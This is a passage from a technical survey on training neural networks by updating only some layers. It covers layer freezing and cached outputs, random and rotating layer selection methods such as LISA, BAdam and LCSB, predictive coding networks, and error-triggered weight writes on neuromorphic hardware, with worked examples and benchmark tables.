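The last row shows how well the predicted object outlines overlap with the true ones. The equilibrium rule beat random freezing every time, but outside CIFAR-10 its lead was only 0.08 to 0.20 points. Evidently, networks can still train well when many updates are skipped, whichever neurons are frozen.

### Why freezing starts at the input

Most of these methods freeze layers strictly in order, starting from the input, partly because the error signal must still pass through a frozen layer to reach any trainable layer below it. Liu and colleagues point out that freezing layers 3 and 4 while layers 1 and 2 keep training gives no speed-up in common software, though in principle it avoids computing the frozen layers' own weight gradients.

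A frozen layer's output can also change when its input does. *SCoTTi* (2023) notes that a frozen neuron's working range can still shift unless every neuron in the layers before it is frozen too. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) deals with this in convolutional networks by cutting the connections from trainable neurons to frozen ones. Cutting such connections doesn't isolate frozen parts of a transformer, because all its blocks read from and write to a shared residual stream.

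Layers don't always settle in order, so a rule that freezes them strictly from the first layer up keeps training a settled layer until those below it are ready. Li and colleagues found that layer 30 of a ResNet-50 settled before layers 10 and 20, which they attribute to residual connections that let some later layers behave like earlier ones. SmartFRZ can freeze a settled layer immediately, although the backward pass still has to go through it to reach the layers below.

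### Storing the outputs of frozen layers

Once the first few layers are frozen, their output for a given example no longer changes, so a program can store it and skip their forward pass as well. In Liu and colleagues' tests, reading a stored batch from disk took about 25 milliseconds and running one BERT block took 11, so storing outputs saved time when more than two blocks were frozen. This made training a further 1.14 times faster on average. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it increased training speed by less than 10%.

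Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training*, found two problems that earlier work had largely overlooked. The first is the size of the stored dataset. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is 150,528 numbers of one byte each, but the output of the first residual block of a ResNet-50 is 802,816 numbers of four bytes each. The stored dataset is therefore 21.3 times the size of the original.

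The second problem is data augmentation, which means showing the network randomly flipped or cropped copies of each image. Flipping a stored output gives a different result from flipping the image and recomputing, because some channels respond differently to a mirrored image. Yang and colleagues store extra copies of the most sensitive channels, computed from flipped images, and compress everything they store. Compared with flipping the stored outputs, this raised accuracy by 0.17 points when fine-tuning ResNet-50 and by 0.2 to 0.5 points when training from scratch.

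With both remedies, fine-tuning ResNet-50 took 24% less computation and 48% less memory than freezing on the FreezeOut schedule alone. Accuracy was 82.43%, compared with 82.60% for full updates. When training from scratch, the method's accuracy was 1.0 to 1.5 points lower than with full updates, and more than half of that loss came from freezing itself. Training was also slightly slower, because the CPU had to decompress the stored outputs.

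### When a still layer hasn't finished

Freezing layers too early does lasting damage. Wang and colleagues froze parts of a ResNet-56 at epoch 20 or 50 of its training on CIFAR-10 and lost up to nearly 2 points of accuracy. In small transformers, whether early freezing slows or speeds up learning can depend on the random seed. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) describes freezing one block of a two-block model for the first 1,000 steps. In one run, freezing the output block delayed the learning of addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the input block brought it forward to step 11,500. With a different seed, freezing either block delayed it.

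A layer's weights can stay the same because the error signal isn't reaching them. If the three-weight chain starts from (2, 1, 0), the zero in w3 blocks the error signal, so w1 and w2 have zero gradients even though the loss is 4.5. One update raises w3 to 0.6, and the gradients of w1 and w2 become −1.08 and −2.16. The same happens in LoRA training, where one thin matrix starts at zero, so the other gets no gradient on the first step.

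The learning rate is a more common cause of a layer slowing down. Cutting it tenfold makes every step of plain gradient descent ten times smaller, however much the layer still has to learn. *Towards On-device Learning on the Edge* (2023) describes neurons slowing down as the learning rate falls and treats them as having learned their function, but slowing down doesn't by itself show that they have. A high learning rate can also make a layer look finished when it isn't, because noisy steps keep it moving around the same region without getting closer to a good solution.

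In two experiments, parts of a network seemed to settle before they had finished changing. Wang and colleagues compared a ResNet-56 during training with its finished version, using a method similar to SVCCA. The first group of layers looked settled from about epoch 50 to epoch 90, but moved closer to its final form when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. In Bragagnolo and colleagues' ResNet-32, the number of neurons that needed updates fell after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then rose. Neurons settled sooner with Adam than with SGD, but the network ended up less accurate (92.01% against 92.96%).

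Egeria addresses this by unfreezing every layer once the learning rate has fallen tenfold since freezing began, then requiring only half as many flat readings before freezing them again. For schedules that cycle the learning rate up and down, users have to write their own unfreezing rule. FreezeOut avoids the problem by lowering each layer's learning rate to zero before freezing it, so every layer takes small steps before it stops training. However, the early layers take theirs while the later layers are still far from finished.

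## Choosing layers at random or in rotation

Greedy selection can leave some layers without updates for long periods, and freezing a layer ends its training. Choosing layers at random or in rotation gives every layer a turn. The argument for this is that most layers need some updates over a training run, so updating all of them matters more than finding the best one at each step.

### Unbiased sampling

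Training one randomly chosen layer at a time can still give the correct gradient on average. The method chooses layer l with probability p_l, divides its gradient g_l by p_l, and sets the other gradients to zero. The average gradient for layer l is then p_l · g_l/p_l = g_l. In the three-weight chain, where the gradients have sizes 1, 2 and 4, choosing each layer with probability 1/3 triples the chosen gradient, to 3, 6 or 12.

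The estimate changes from draw to draw, and the more it varies, the smaller the steps have to be. Its variance is

Σ g_l²/p_l − Σ g_l².

Suppose three weights have gradients of size 1, 2 and 4, and one is chosen at random to update, with its gradient divided by the probability of choosing it. With equal probabilities, the variance is 3 · (1 + 4 + 16) − 21 = 42. With probabilities proportional to gradient size (1/7, 2/7 and 4/7), the rescaled gradient has size 7 whichever weight is chosen, and the variance falls to 49 − 21 = 28. Wangni, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Gradient Sparsification for Communication-Efficient Distributed Optimization* that probabilities proportional to size, capped at 1, give the lowest variance for a given average number of weights chosen. They wanted to shrink the messages between machines that train a model together, but the same formula applies to choosing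 layers. Gradient size can therefore guide the random choice without biasing the gradient estimate.

Low variance doesn't guarantee the fastest progress on the next step. On the scale of the coordinate descent guarantee, the greedy step scored 16 and a draw with equal probabilities averaged 7. A proportional draw averages 10.4 without the division by p_l, and 9 with it at the best learning rate. The division makes the steps for the smallest and largest gradients equally long, so the step for the smallest is too long for its slope.

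### Keeping the largest entries and sampling the rest

*Variance Reduction with Sparse Gradients* (Elibol, Jordan and Lei, 2020) combines greedy and random choice. Its random-top-k operator takes a gradient with d entries and keeps the k₁ entries expected to be largest. It then draws k₂ of the remaining entries at random, multiplies them by (d − k₁)/k₂, and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose an operator may keep two of the chain's three gradients, (1, 2, 4). Top-k always gives (0, 2, 4). Random-top-k keeps the 4 and doubles one of the other two, chosen at random, which gives (2, 0, 4) or (0, 4, 4). Each of these has a squared error of 5, against 1 for top-k. But the two results average to the true gradient, while top-k always sets the first entry to 0. If the gradient stayed the same, the average of more than five random results would have a lower expected squared error than top-k.

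The operator must locate the large entries before computing them, so Elibol and colleagues keep a running average of past gradient sizes and restart it from an accurate large-batch gradient at regular intervals. The greedy half of the operator helps only if a few entries dominate, and that depended mostly on the network. After training on photos of house numbers, a small convolutional network had a running average about as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 8 of the network's 62,000 weights. For the larger ResNet-18, the figure was about 2.6 million of 11.2 million, so choosing the largest entries offered little benefit. Elibol and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of sparse backward pass is hard to program in common software.

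### Controlling the added variance

Wang, Chen and Zhu (2024), in *Efficient Backpropagation with Variance-Controlled Adaptive Sampling*, use unbiased sampling inside the backward pass. Their method, VCAS, samples examples and tokens, so every layer still gets an update at every step. At each layer, starting from the output, it does the following:

1. It keeps each example with a probability proportional to the norm of that example's error signal, divides the kept signals by their probabilities, and passes only these down. Fewer examples remain at each lower layer.
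2. For the layer's own weight gradient, it samples again among the remaining tokens, with probabilities proportional to the norm of the token's error signal times the norm of its input.

The backward pass multiplies the error signal by matrices and slopes that the forward pass has already fixed, so a signal that is correct on average at one layer is still correct on average at the next. The truncated signal in meProp is not correct on average, so its errors can build up as it passes back through the layers.

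VCAS also adjusts how much it keeps. Every few hundred steps, it uses six extra passes to estimate the variance from training on small batches and the variance added by sampling. Each of the two kinds of sampling is allowed to add 2.5% of the batch variance. If it adds more, VCAS keeps more examples or tokens, and if it adds less, VCAS keeps fewer. Training already works despite the batch variance, so about 5% more should make little difference.

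When BERT-large was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, VCAS used 44% less computation than ordinary training and reached 86.63% accuracy, compared with 86.58%. Selective-Backprop, set to save the same amount of computation, reached 85.18%. Training time fell much less than computation did. BERT-large took 4.4 hours instead of 5.5, or 19% less, and a large vision transformer on ImageNet took 21% less time with half the computation. The saving also depends on the task, and for pretraining BERT-base it was 22% of the computation.

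### LISA: a few random layers at a time

Choosing whole layers at random also saves memory, because frozen layers need no gradients or optimizer averages. In *LISA*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that during LoRA training, the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, or the output layer, which turns the last vectors into predictions, had far larger weight norms than the layers between them, often by a factor of hundreds. Full updates produced no such pattern. Pan and colleagues reasoned that ordinary weights could imitate LoRA if the middle layers trained less often, so they set each layer's probability of being trained from the ratio of its weight norms under the two kinds of training.

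In practice, LISA uses a simpler rule. It always trains the embedding and output layers. Every K steps, it picks a few of the middle layers, typically two or four, with equal probability, and freezes the rest.

LISA's full name, "Layerwise Importance Sampled AdamW", has caused confusion. The paper on LCSB, a later method, describes LISA as sampling layers by gradient norm, but LISA does not use gradient norms. Tian and colleagues correctly call its sampling uniform, and Pan and colleagues themselves list this as a limitation.

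The table compares LISA with LoRA and full updates on two LLaMA-2 models. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that an AI judge scores out of 10, and GSM8K is the test of school-level word problems.

| Method | Memory, 7B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 70B | GSM8K, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23 GB | 4.45 | 6.10 | 59.4% |
| LISA | 23 GB | 4.94 | 6.72 | 61.1% |
| Full update | 59 GB | 4.75 | 6.25 | 67.1% |

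LISA beat full updates on MT-Bench but scored 6 points lower on GSM8K. Pan and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench gain to a regularizing effect of training few layers at once. They repeated the 7B run with three random draws of layers and got MT-Bench scores of 4.94, 4.92 and 4.89, so the particular layers drawn mattered little. Switching layers more often helped up to a point, and drawing eight layers at a time worked better than drawing two.

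### BAdam: one block after another

*BAdam* (Luo, Yu and Li, 2024) replaces the random draw with a rotation. It trains one block of a transformer for K steps with Adam, deletes that block's running averages, and moves on to the next. Once it has trained every block, it starts again.

Standard Adam training needs about 18 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit copy used in the forward and backward passes, 4 for a more precise copy, 4 for the gradient and 8 for the two running averages. BAdam needs 2 bytes for every parameter, plus 16 for each one in the active block. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this reduced memory use from an estimated 145 GB to 23.5 GB, which fits on one consumer graphics card.

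The rotation also shortens the backward pass, which can stop at the active block. It goes through about half of the blocks on average over a full rotation. The backward passes took 1.74 hours per epoch, compared with 3.20 for LoRA. Even when the active block is the first, the backward pass takes about half the usual time (0.33 seconds instead of 0.64), because it computes no weight gradients for the blocks above.

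Luo and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, each full rotation lowers the loss by at least an amount proportional to the squared norm of the whole gradient. This bound includes every block's gradient, which is the coverage argument in its simplest setting. The proof doesn't cover gradients from small batches. In their experiments, loss curves were similar whether they rotated from input to output, from output to input or in a reshuffled order, and for values of K from 10 to 200.

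On MT-Bench, Llama 3 averaged 6.65 when trained with BAdam at the lower of two learning rates, compared with 6.23 for Adam on all blocks and 6.27 for LoRA. On six mathematics tests, BAdam's average of 44.4% was close to Adam's 44.1%, although Adam scored higher on GSM8K (54.5% to 48.1%). Luo and colleagues suspect that BAdam preserves more of the model's general knowledge because each batch changes only one block.

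### Favouring large gradients without ignoring the rest

A sampler can also lean towards large gradients while still reaching every part. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MISA*, start from the expected fall in loss when block b has probability p_b, which is at least proportional to Σ p_b‖g_b‖². Putting all the probability on the largest gradient maximizes this sum, and that is greedy selection. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from equal probabilities, and the best choice becomes

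p_b = exp(η‖g_b‖²) / Σ_i exp(η‖g_i‖²).

GRASS uses the same softmax form, with 1/τ in place of η, and η here is not the learning rate. For gradients of 1, 2 and 4 and η = 0.1, the probabilities are 14.6%, 19.8% and 65.6%. At η = 0 the probabilities are equal, and for very large η the choice is greedy. Like GRASS, MISA adjusts the gradient norms for size and updates those norms only for the blocks it trains, but it draws single weight matrices instead of whole layers.

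The table gives average accuracy on eight commonsense tests and four arithmetic tests:

| Method | Llama 3 8B, commonsense | Llama 3 8B, arithmetic | Qwen2.5 7B, commonsense | Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 82.5% | 71.9% | 88.2% | 81.3% |
| LISA | 85.9% | 70.7% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| BAdam | 84.8% | 72.0% | 88.1% | 80.9% |
| MISA (3% of weights at a time) | 86.6% | 73.6% | 88.5% | 82.0% |
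| Full update | 86.7% | – | 89.3% | – |

MISA led LISA and BAdam by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Unlike them, it uses gradient sizes and samples smaller pieces of the network, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. LISA and BAdam were clearly better than LoRA only on the commonsense tests with Llama.

### What happens to the correction under Adam

The update rules of LISA, MISA and LCSB do not divide by p_l. With plain gradient descent and fixed probabilities, each layer still moves against its own gradient on average, but its effective learning rate is p_l·η, so rarely drawn layers learn more slowly. If all layers have the same probability, a single higher learning rate can make up for this.

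With Adam, the division would change almost nothing, because multiplying all of a layer's gradients by the same number leaves the step unchanged. A layer that trains a quarter of the time, with steps of the usual size, moves about a quarter as far as with full updates. Raising the layer's learning rate instead would restore the average movement. The smaller movement is deliberate in LISA, which was designed to move the middle layers less.

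Unbiased gradients also don't guarantee unbiased steps, because Adam divides by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients that includes the sampling noise. VCAS keeps this effect small, since 5% more variance can raise √v by at most about 2.5%.

### Skipping layers in the backward pass

LISA still has to carry the error signal through frozen layers to reach an active layer below them. *DropBP* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead detaches randomly chosen layers, so the error signal goes around them. Fine-tuning LLaMA2 models with LoRA took about 44% less time when an average of 87.5% of the layers were detached at each step.

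Woo and colleagues compared random dropping with freezing the lowest 87.5% of the layers throughout training, which tests whether spreading the updates across layers helps. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.7% with random dropping, 42.9% with fixed freezing and 44.7% when every layer trained. It had scored 45.7% before any fine-tuning, so these scores are weak evidence of what it learned. The loss on held-out examples of the fine-tuning data is better evidence, and it fell much more slowly with fixed freezing than with random dropping.

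After the first tenth of training, DropBP measures how much the network's gradient norms change when the backward pass skips each layer, then drops the layers with large changes less often. These tend to be the first and last layers. At the lower of two learning rates, this adjustment made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter model's score on commonsense tests (66.6%, against 66.4% when all layers were dropped equally often), but it raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 66.6% to 67.7%. At the higher learning rate, dropping all layers equally often sometimes made training of the smaller model diverge.

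*LCSB* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) combines random detaching with momentum. It updates all layers for the first 50 steps, then selects a fixed share uniformly at random at each step. It detaches the other layers, which leaves the network's output unchanged but gives those layers' LoRA matrices a zero gradient.

Adam keeps moving a skipped layer whose gradient is set to zero, because m, the running average of the layer's gradients, shrinks by only about 10% per step. If half of the layers train at each step and a layer's gradient is steady, its m settles at about half the usual value. The square root of v, the running average of squared gradients, settles at about 0.71 of its usual value. The layer then moves about 0.71 times the usual distance per step, averaged over all steps, compared with 0.5 times if it were frozen whenever it was skipped.

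Park and colleagues present LCSB as block coordinate descent, but LCSB differs from that method in two ways. The parameters of skipped layers still change, and a selected layer below a detached one receives an approximate error signal. If the detached layer's own contribution is 0.5 times its input, for example, the true signal below it is 1.5 times the signal above, but LCSB passes the signal above down unchanged.

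With half the layers selected, LCSB trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B 1.35 times faster than full updates, with a 1.05% higher loss on Wikipedia text. LISA's loss was only 0.20% higher than with full updates, but it trained only 1.18 times faster. Stochastic depth, which also drops layers from the forward pass, ended with a 3.78% higher loss.

Park and colleagues also report a 4.55-times speed-up from lowering the selected share from 90% to 20% during training, which is harder to accept. Their own timings on a phone-style setup were 3.5 seconds for a forward pass and 5.6 seconds for a backward pass, so even removing the backward pass would give a speed-up of at most 2.6 times.

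### Random choice against informed choice

Park and colleagues also compared selection rules on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, selecting 30% of the layers at each step:

| Rule | Loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal probabilities | 2.720 | 108 s |
| Rotation | 2.806 | 106 s |
| Importance sampling by gradient norm | 2.801 | 519 s |
| Full update, for comparison | 2.678 | 130 s |

Random choice gave the lowest loss and was almost five times faster than importance sampling, but the test was very small, with one model, one random seed, and 1,000 steps on single texts of 256 tokens. The overhead of scoring can explain the difference in time but not in loss, since rotation needs no scores and ended with as high a loss as importance sampling. The importance scores were also nearly equal, with a standard deviation below 15% of their mean, so importance sampling should have behaved much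 like random choice. Chance is a plausible explanation for the 0.08 gap in loss.

The time is also puzzling, because the published pseudocode updates the scores from gradients that the step has already computed, which should take very little time. The timings are inconsistent too, since the paper elsewhere gives 108 seconds for selecting half the layers and 96 seconds for 30%. This test is not enough to support Park and colleagues' conclusion that uniform selection is optimal.

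Choosing random layers once for the whole run is a different method, because the layers left out never train. Three papers from 2026 test it with LoRA, with varying results. In *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), training 8 randomly chosen layers out of 36 gave 40.7% accuracy on a scheduling task, and training 8 layers chosen by their activity gave 39.8%, a difference well within the noise. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) reports that training a random subset preserved a model's earlier abilities better than training every layer, but training a subset chosen by similarity scores preserved them better than either.

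*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that an informed choice of layers beats a random one. When 12 of 36 layers were trained, choosing them with a short calibration run gave 25% lower perplexity than choosing them at random (roughly 12.3 against 16.4). Training all 36 layers gave 5.75, so training only 12 raised perplexity more than choosing those 12 at random did.

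## Local prediction errors as the signal

All the methods so far train layers with an error signal that the backward pass carries from the output. In predictive coding, each layer instead learns from a local prediction error, the difference between its activity and a neighbouring layer's prediction of it. A layer with no prediction error keeps its weights, so no separate rule is needed to choose which layers to train.

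The idea comes from neuroscience. Stenlund's *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) traces it to Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed in 1867 that perception is unconscious inference, and to Rao and Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex. In that model, higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send back only the errors. In backpropagation, each weight's update depends on all the weights between it and the output. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) notes that this is why many researchers believe the brain cannot implement backpropagation.

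### How a predictive coding network learns

A predictive coding network has the same weights as an ordinary network, but training adjusts its activities as well. In Stenlund's tutorial each layer predicts the layer below it, as in the cortex model. Networks that classify usually predict from input to output instead, and the formulas here follow that convention, which Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, also use. Write z_l for the activity of layer l and μ_l for the prediction that the previous layer makes of it, which in a linear layer is W_l·z_{l−1}. The local prediction error is

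ε_l = z_l − μ_l,

and the energy of the network is half the sum of the squared errors over all the layers, E = ½ Σ ‖ε_l‖².

Training on one example takes three stages:

1. A forward pass sets each hidden layer's activity to its prediction. The program then holds the output layer at the target.
2. The weights stay fixed while the hidden activities settle. Each settling step moves them a little way down the energy's slope: z_l ← z_l − λ(ε_l − W_{l+1}ᵀε_{l+1}), where λ is the step size.
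3. Each weight matrix changes by the local error times the presynaptic activity, which is the activity of the layer feeding into it: W_l ← W_l + η·ε_l·z_{l−1}ᵀ.

The settling rule has two terms because z_l appears in two of the errors. The first term pulls the activity back towards its prediction, and the second changes it to better predict the next layer. With a nonlinearity, its slope also multiplies the errors. The weight update has the same form as in backpropagation, with the local error in place of the error signal and the opposite sign, because the local error is the target minus the prediction. Stenlund notes that the weight update needs only quantities available at the two ends of a connection. Settling is less local, since each neuron needs a weighted sum of the errors in the neighbouring layer.

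### Two settling steps in the three-weight chain

In the three-weight chain, the forward pass sets both hidden activities to 2 and predicts an output of 1. Holding the output at 3 creates an output error of 2, while both hidden errors are zero. This example uses λ = 0.1.

In the first settling step, the activity of layer 2 rises by 0.1 · 0.5 · 2 = 0.1, to 2.1. The activity of layer 1 doesn't change, because the error above it was still zero. In the second step, layer 1 receives the new error of 0.1 from layer 2, and its activity rises by 0.1 · 1 · 0.1 = 0.01. The activity of layer 2 rises to about 2.19.

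| | Local errors (layers 1, 2, 3) | Energy | Weight changes divided by η (w1, w2, w3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the forward pass | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 4 |
| After one settling step | 0, 0.1, 1.95 | 1.91 | 0, 0.2, 4.1 |
| After two settling steps | 0.01, 0.18, 1.91 | 1.83 | 0.01, 0.36, 4.17 |
| Fully settled | 0.67, 0.67, 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67, 1.78, 4.44 |
| Backpropagation, signs reversed | 1, 1, 2 | – | 1, 2, 4 |

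In a predictive coding network, T settling steps train only the last T + 1 layers, a form of selection that no one designed. The layers that learn are always the ones nearest the output, whatever the data. But Lee and colleagues found that blurred or noisy images call for tuning the first block, which is the last to receive an error.

### Why the selection is a defect

Early layers receive the error late, and it is tiny when it arrives. *Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) shows by induction that each hop multiplies the first signal by λ, so a layer k hops from the output first moves by an amount proportional to λᵏ. For λ = 0.1 and ten hops, the first signal is one ten-billionth of the output error, before counting the effect of the weights.

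In practice the signal can stall. In *ePC* (2025), Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues found that a non-zero error in one layer often went many steps without causing a detectable change in the next, and that reaching the bottom layers took exponentially many steps. Rounding is a likely reason. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to an activity near 1 changes nothing. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025), Qi, Forasassi and colleagues found that the energy was orders of magnitude larger in layers near the label than in the first layers, which had almost none.

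More settling steps don't reliably give every layer a useful error signal. Li (2026), in *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks*, gave a 20-layer network 30 settling steps, enough in principle for the error to reach every layer, but only 4 layers received a non-trivial update. Innocenti and colleagues showed that deeper networks also settle more slowly, because the energy becomes steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The activities can therefore be changing very little while the network is still far from settled. Even a fully settled network can have weak errors in its early layers. Each layer's error is then the next layer's error multiplied by Wᵀ, so if these matrices shrink the error, it gets smaller with each layer toward the input, as it does in backpropagation.

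Standard predictive coding loses accuracy sharply as networks get deeper. Mohammadi and Ororbia trained plain networks with 128 units per layer on MNIST, where guessing gives about 10% accuracy. Standard predictive coding reached 97.8% with 4 layers, 92.1% with 8, 35.5% with 16 and 13.4% with 32. Backpropagation reached 97.1% with 32 layers.

### Getting the error to the early layers

Innocenti and colleagues' method, μPC, adds residual connections and multiplies each hidden layer's output by 1/√(N·L), where N is the width and L the depth, so that activities neither vanish nor explode in a deep network. With as many settling steps as hidden layers, it trained networks of up to 128 layers, reaching about 98% accuracy on MNIST in 5 epochs and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, in under 15. With a single settling step, performance fell, and more so in deeper networks.

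High accuracy at that depth doesn't show that every layer learned. Mohammadi and Ororbia object that the residual connections can carry a copy of the input almost to the output, so the network can do well while its middle layers hardly change. In their 64-layer test of μPC, the error needed thousands of settling steps to reach the early layers. Li found that scaling a 20-layer network in a similar way raised the number of layers with non-trivial updates only from 4 to 5, which supports the objection.

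Mohammadi and Ororbia therefore left out residual connections, so that the input had to pass through every layer to reach the output. They added "error highways", fixed random matrices that carry the current output error directly to the hidden layers at every settling step. The size of this added signal doesn't depend on depth. When they varied its strength in a 64-layer network, accuracy stayed near chance for very weak signals, rose to a wide plateau, and collapsed when the signal was too strong. In a 32-layer network, accuracy was 95.6% with highways to every layer and 93.9% with highways to every fifth layer. With highways to every tenth layer, it fell to 84.0% and varied widely between runs.

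Li instead changed the order in which activities settle. The method divides 20 layers into four chunks of five. It first settles the activities at the boundaries between chunks, then those inside. The error crosses the boundaries in three hops, and all 20 layers received non-trivial updates. Li calls the method fully local, but in the first stage each chunk's prediction runs through five layers, so adjusting a boundary activity requires a short backward pass through them.

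| Method | Layers | Dataset | Accuracy | Backpropagation, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 128 | MNIST | 12.8% | 95.0% |
| Error highways | 128 | MNIST | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Standard predictive coding | 128 | Fashion-MNIST | 12.4% | 85.6% |
| Error highways | 128 | Fashion-MNIST | 82.1% | 85.6% |
| Standard predictive coding | 20 | CIFAR-10 | 41.7% | 51.0% |
| Boundaries first | 20 | CIFAR-10 | 51.4% | 51.0% |

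These are easy datasets or weak networks. Fully connected layers suit CIFAR-10 badly, and backpropagation reaches only 51% with them, far below the 96% that Rüb and colleagues got from full updates of a pretrained network. Qi and colleagues went further, training 15-layer convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They multiply a layer's error by a large factor when the signal first reaches that layer, which strengthens the signal passed to the next one. They report results competitive with backpropagation.

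The optimizer can compensate too. Alonso, Krichmar and Neftci (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Optimization in Predictive Coding Networks*, found that early layers get much smaller weight updates than late ones, and suggest that this is why training stops in poor solutions near the starting weights. Adam makes the updates more equal across layers, but it uses extra memory for every weight. The paper's own optimizer, MQ, keeps one running average of update size per layer and raises the learning rate where that average is small. Like the other remedies, MQ spreads the updates over more of the network.

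### What settling costs, and when it matches backpropagation

Backpropagation needs three matrix products per layer. Predictive coding needs one for the forward pass, two for each settling step (one to pass the errors back and one to recompute the predictions) and one for the weight update, or 2T + 2 for T steps. Alonso and colleagues put the usual T at 15 or more, which means at least 32 products, about eleven times as many as backpropagation. A μPC network with 128 hidden layers and 128 settling steps needs 258, or 86 times as many. A program could skip the layers that the error has not reached yet, but few such layers can remain for long if the early layers are to learn. Alonso and colleagues reduce the computation by updating the activities in sequence, which moves errors through the network faster. In one test they used 5 settling steps instead of 20.

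The heavy computation would matter less on hardware that runs all the layers at once, which is why Stenlund considers these networks promising for brain-inspired chips. On ordinary processors, the extra computation is only worthwhile if it provides something that backpropagation doesn't, and under some conditions it produces exactly the same update as backpropagation.

One such condition is a step size of 1, with each layer's weights changing when the error first reaches that layer. In the chain, w3 changes before any settling, by 2 · 2 = 4 times the learning rate. The first settling step raises layer 2's activity from 2 to 3, which gives that layer an error of 1 and changes w2 by 1 · 2 = 2 times the learning rate. The second step gives layer 1 an error of 1 and changes w1 by 1 times the learning rate. Backpropagation gives the same changes. Song, Lukasiewicz and colleagues published an exact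 equivalence of this kind in 2020.

The other condition concerns networks that settle fully. Millidge and colleagues proved that the settled errors then follow the same layer-to-layer formula as backpropagation's error signals, except that the slopes of the nonlinearities are computed at the settled activities instead of the forward-pass activities. The closer the two sets of activities are, the closer the updates are to backpropagation's. The chain has no nonlinearities, so its settled errors are exactly two thirds the size of the error signals, in the same 1 : 1 : 2 proportions. For linear residual networks, Innocenti and colleagues proved that the settled energy of μPC approaches the ordinary loss as the width becomes much larger than the depth. In their tests, the energy and the loss matched before training when the width was about 32 times the depth, but drifted apart during training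 in large networks.

Predictive coding may be more useful where it differs from backpropagation. In the settled chain the activities are 2.67, 3.33 and 3. If each weight then changes just enough to produce the next settled activity from the previous one, the weights become 2.67, 1.25 and 0.9, and the output is exactly the target, 3. Full gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 overshot to 5.06 because it computed each weight's change as if the others would stay the same. Alonso and colleagues show that, under certain settings, predictive coding approximates implicit gradient descent, which uses the gradient at the new weights instead of the old ones and takes some account of curvature. In their simulations it often reduced the loss faster than ordinary gradient descent. But this advantage comes from coordinating changes in all the layers, so it isn't evidence for updating only some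 of them.

### Writing a weight only when the error is large

On some chips, the reason to skip an update is that storing it uses energy and wears down the hardware. Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of biological neurons, which communicate in brief pulses called spikes. Some designs store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memristor, a tiny device that a voltage pulse can reprogram. A rule that learns continuously would reprogram these devices at every time step.

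Payvand, Fouda and colleagues (2019), in *Error-triggered Three-Factor Learning Dynamics for Crossbar Arrays*, proposed writing weight updates only when a neuron's error exceeds a threshold θ. Each layer has its own fixed random connections to a set of outputs, one per class, and its error comes from comparing those outputs with the correct label, not from a neighbour's prediction. No error passes between layers. In their later version, *On-Chip Error-triggered Learning of Multi-layer Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2020), the number of updates a neuron triggers is its error divided by θ, rounded down. With θ = 0.5, an error of 1.2 triggers two updates and an error of 0.3 triggers none. Each update changes the weight in proportion to the recent input on that connection, and only if the neuron is close to its firing threshold.

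The program raises θ when updates come too often and lowers it when they are too rare. Both papers tested targets of 50 and 10 error events per simulated second, compared with 1,000 when learning is continuous. The recordings came from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole frames. The table gives the share of test recordings that the networks misclassified, with the number of updates in brackets.

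| Test | Continuous | 50 per second | 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures, 2019 | 3.82% (1 million) | 4.22% (50,000) | 6.25% (10,000) |
| Handwritten digits, 2019 | 2.30% (1.5 million) | 2.31% (75,000) | 2.71% (45,000) |
| Hand gestures, 2020 | 4.07% (8 million) | 5.62% (424,000) | 6.52% (128,000) |
| Handwritten digits, 2020 | 1.74% (1.3 million) | 2.34% (67,000) | 3.51% (14,500) |

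Cutting the updates about twentyfold lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 1.55 percentage points. The hundredfold reduction reported in the 2019 paper's abstract raised the error rate by nearly two thirds in the gesture test. The rule also does not accumulate errors below the threshold, so small, steady errors never change the weights, as in meProp without its later correction.

In 2020, Payvand and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit that records each input only as present or absent. This raised the error rate in every setting, to 9.58% for gestures at 10 events per second. In some of those runs, 10 events per second gave worse accuracy than 50 even with the same total number of updates, so waiting longer didn't always make each write more useful. The hardware may still require the lower rate. Payvand and colleagues estimate that a block of memristors serving 1,000 neurons, updated one neuron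 at a time, could handle at most 10 error events per second, compared with 78 for a block serving 128.

Payvand and colleagues simulated the learning on GPUs and the circuits separately, without building a chip. Stewart, Neumeier and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing*, ran a related rule on Loihi, an Intel research chip that stores weights in digital memory. The rule counts a neuron's spikes over a time window, subtracts the count from a target, and changes the weights only if the difference is beyond a threshold. Only the last layer learned on the chip. The team had already trained the whole network on ordinary hardware, using a method designed to help it learn new classes from very few examples.

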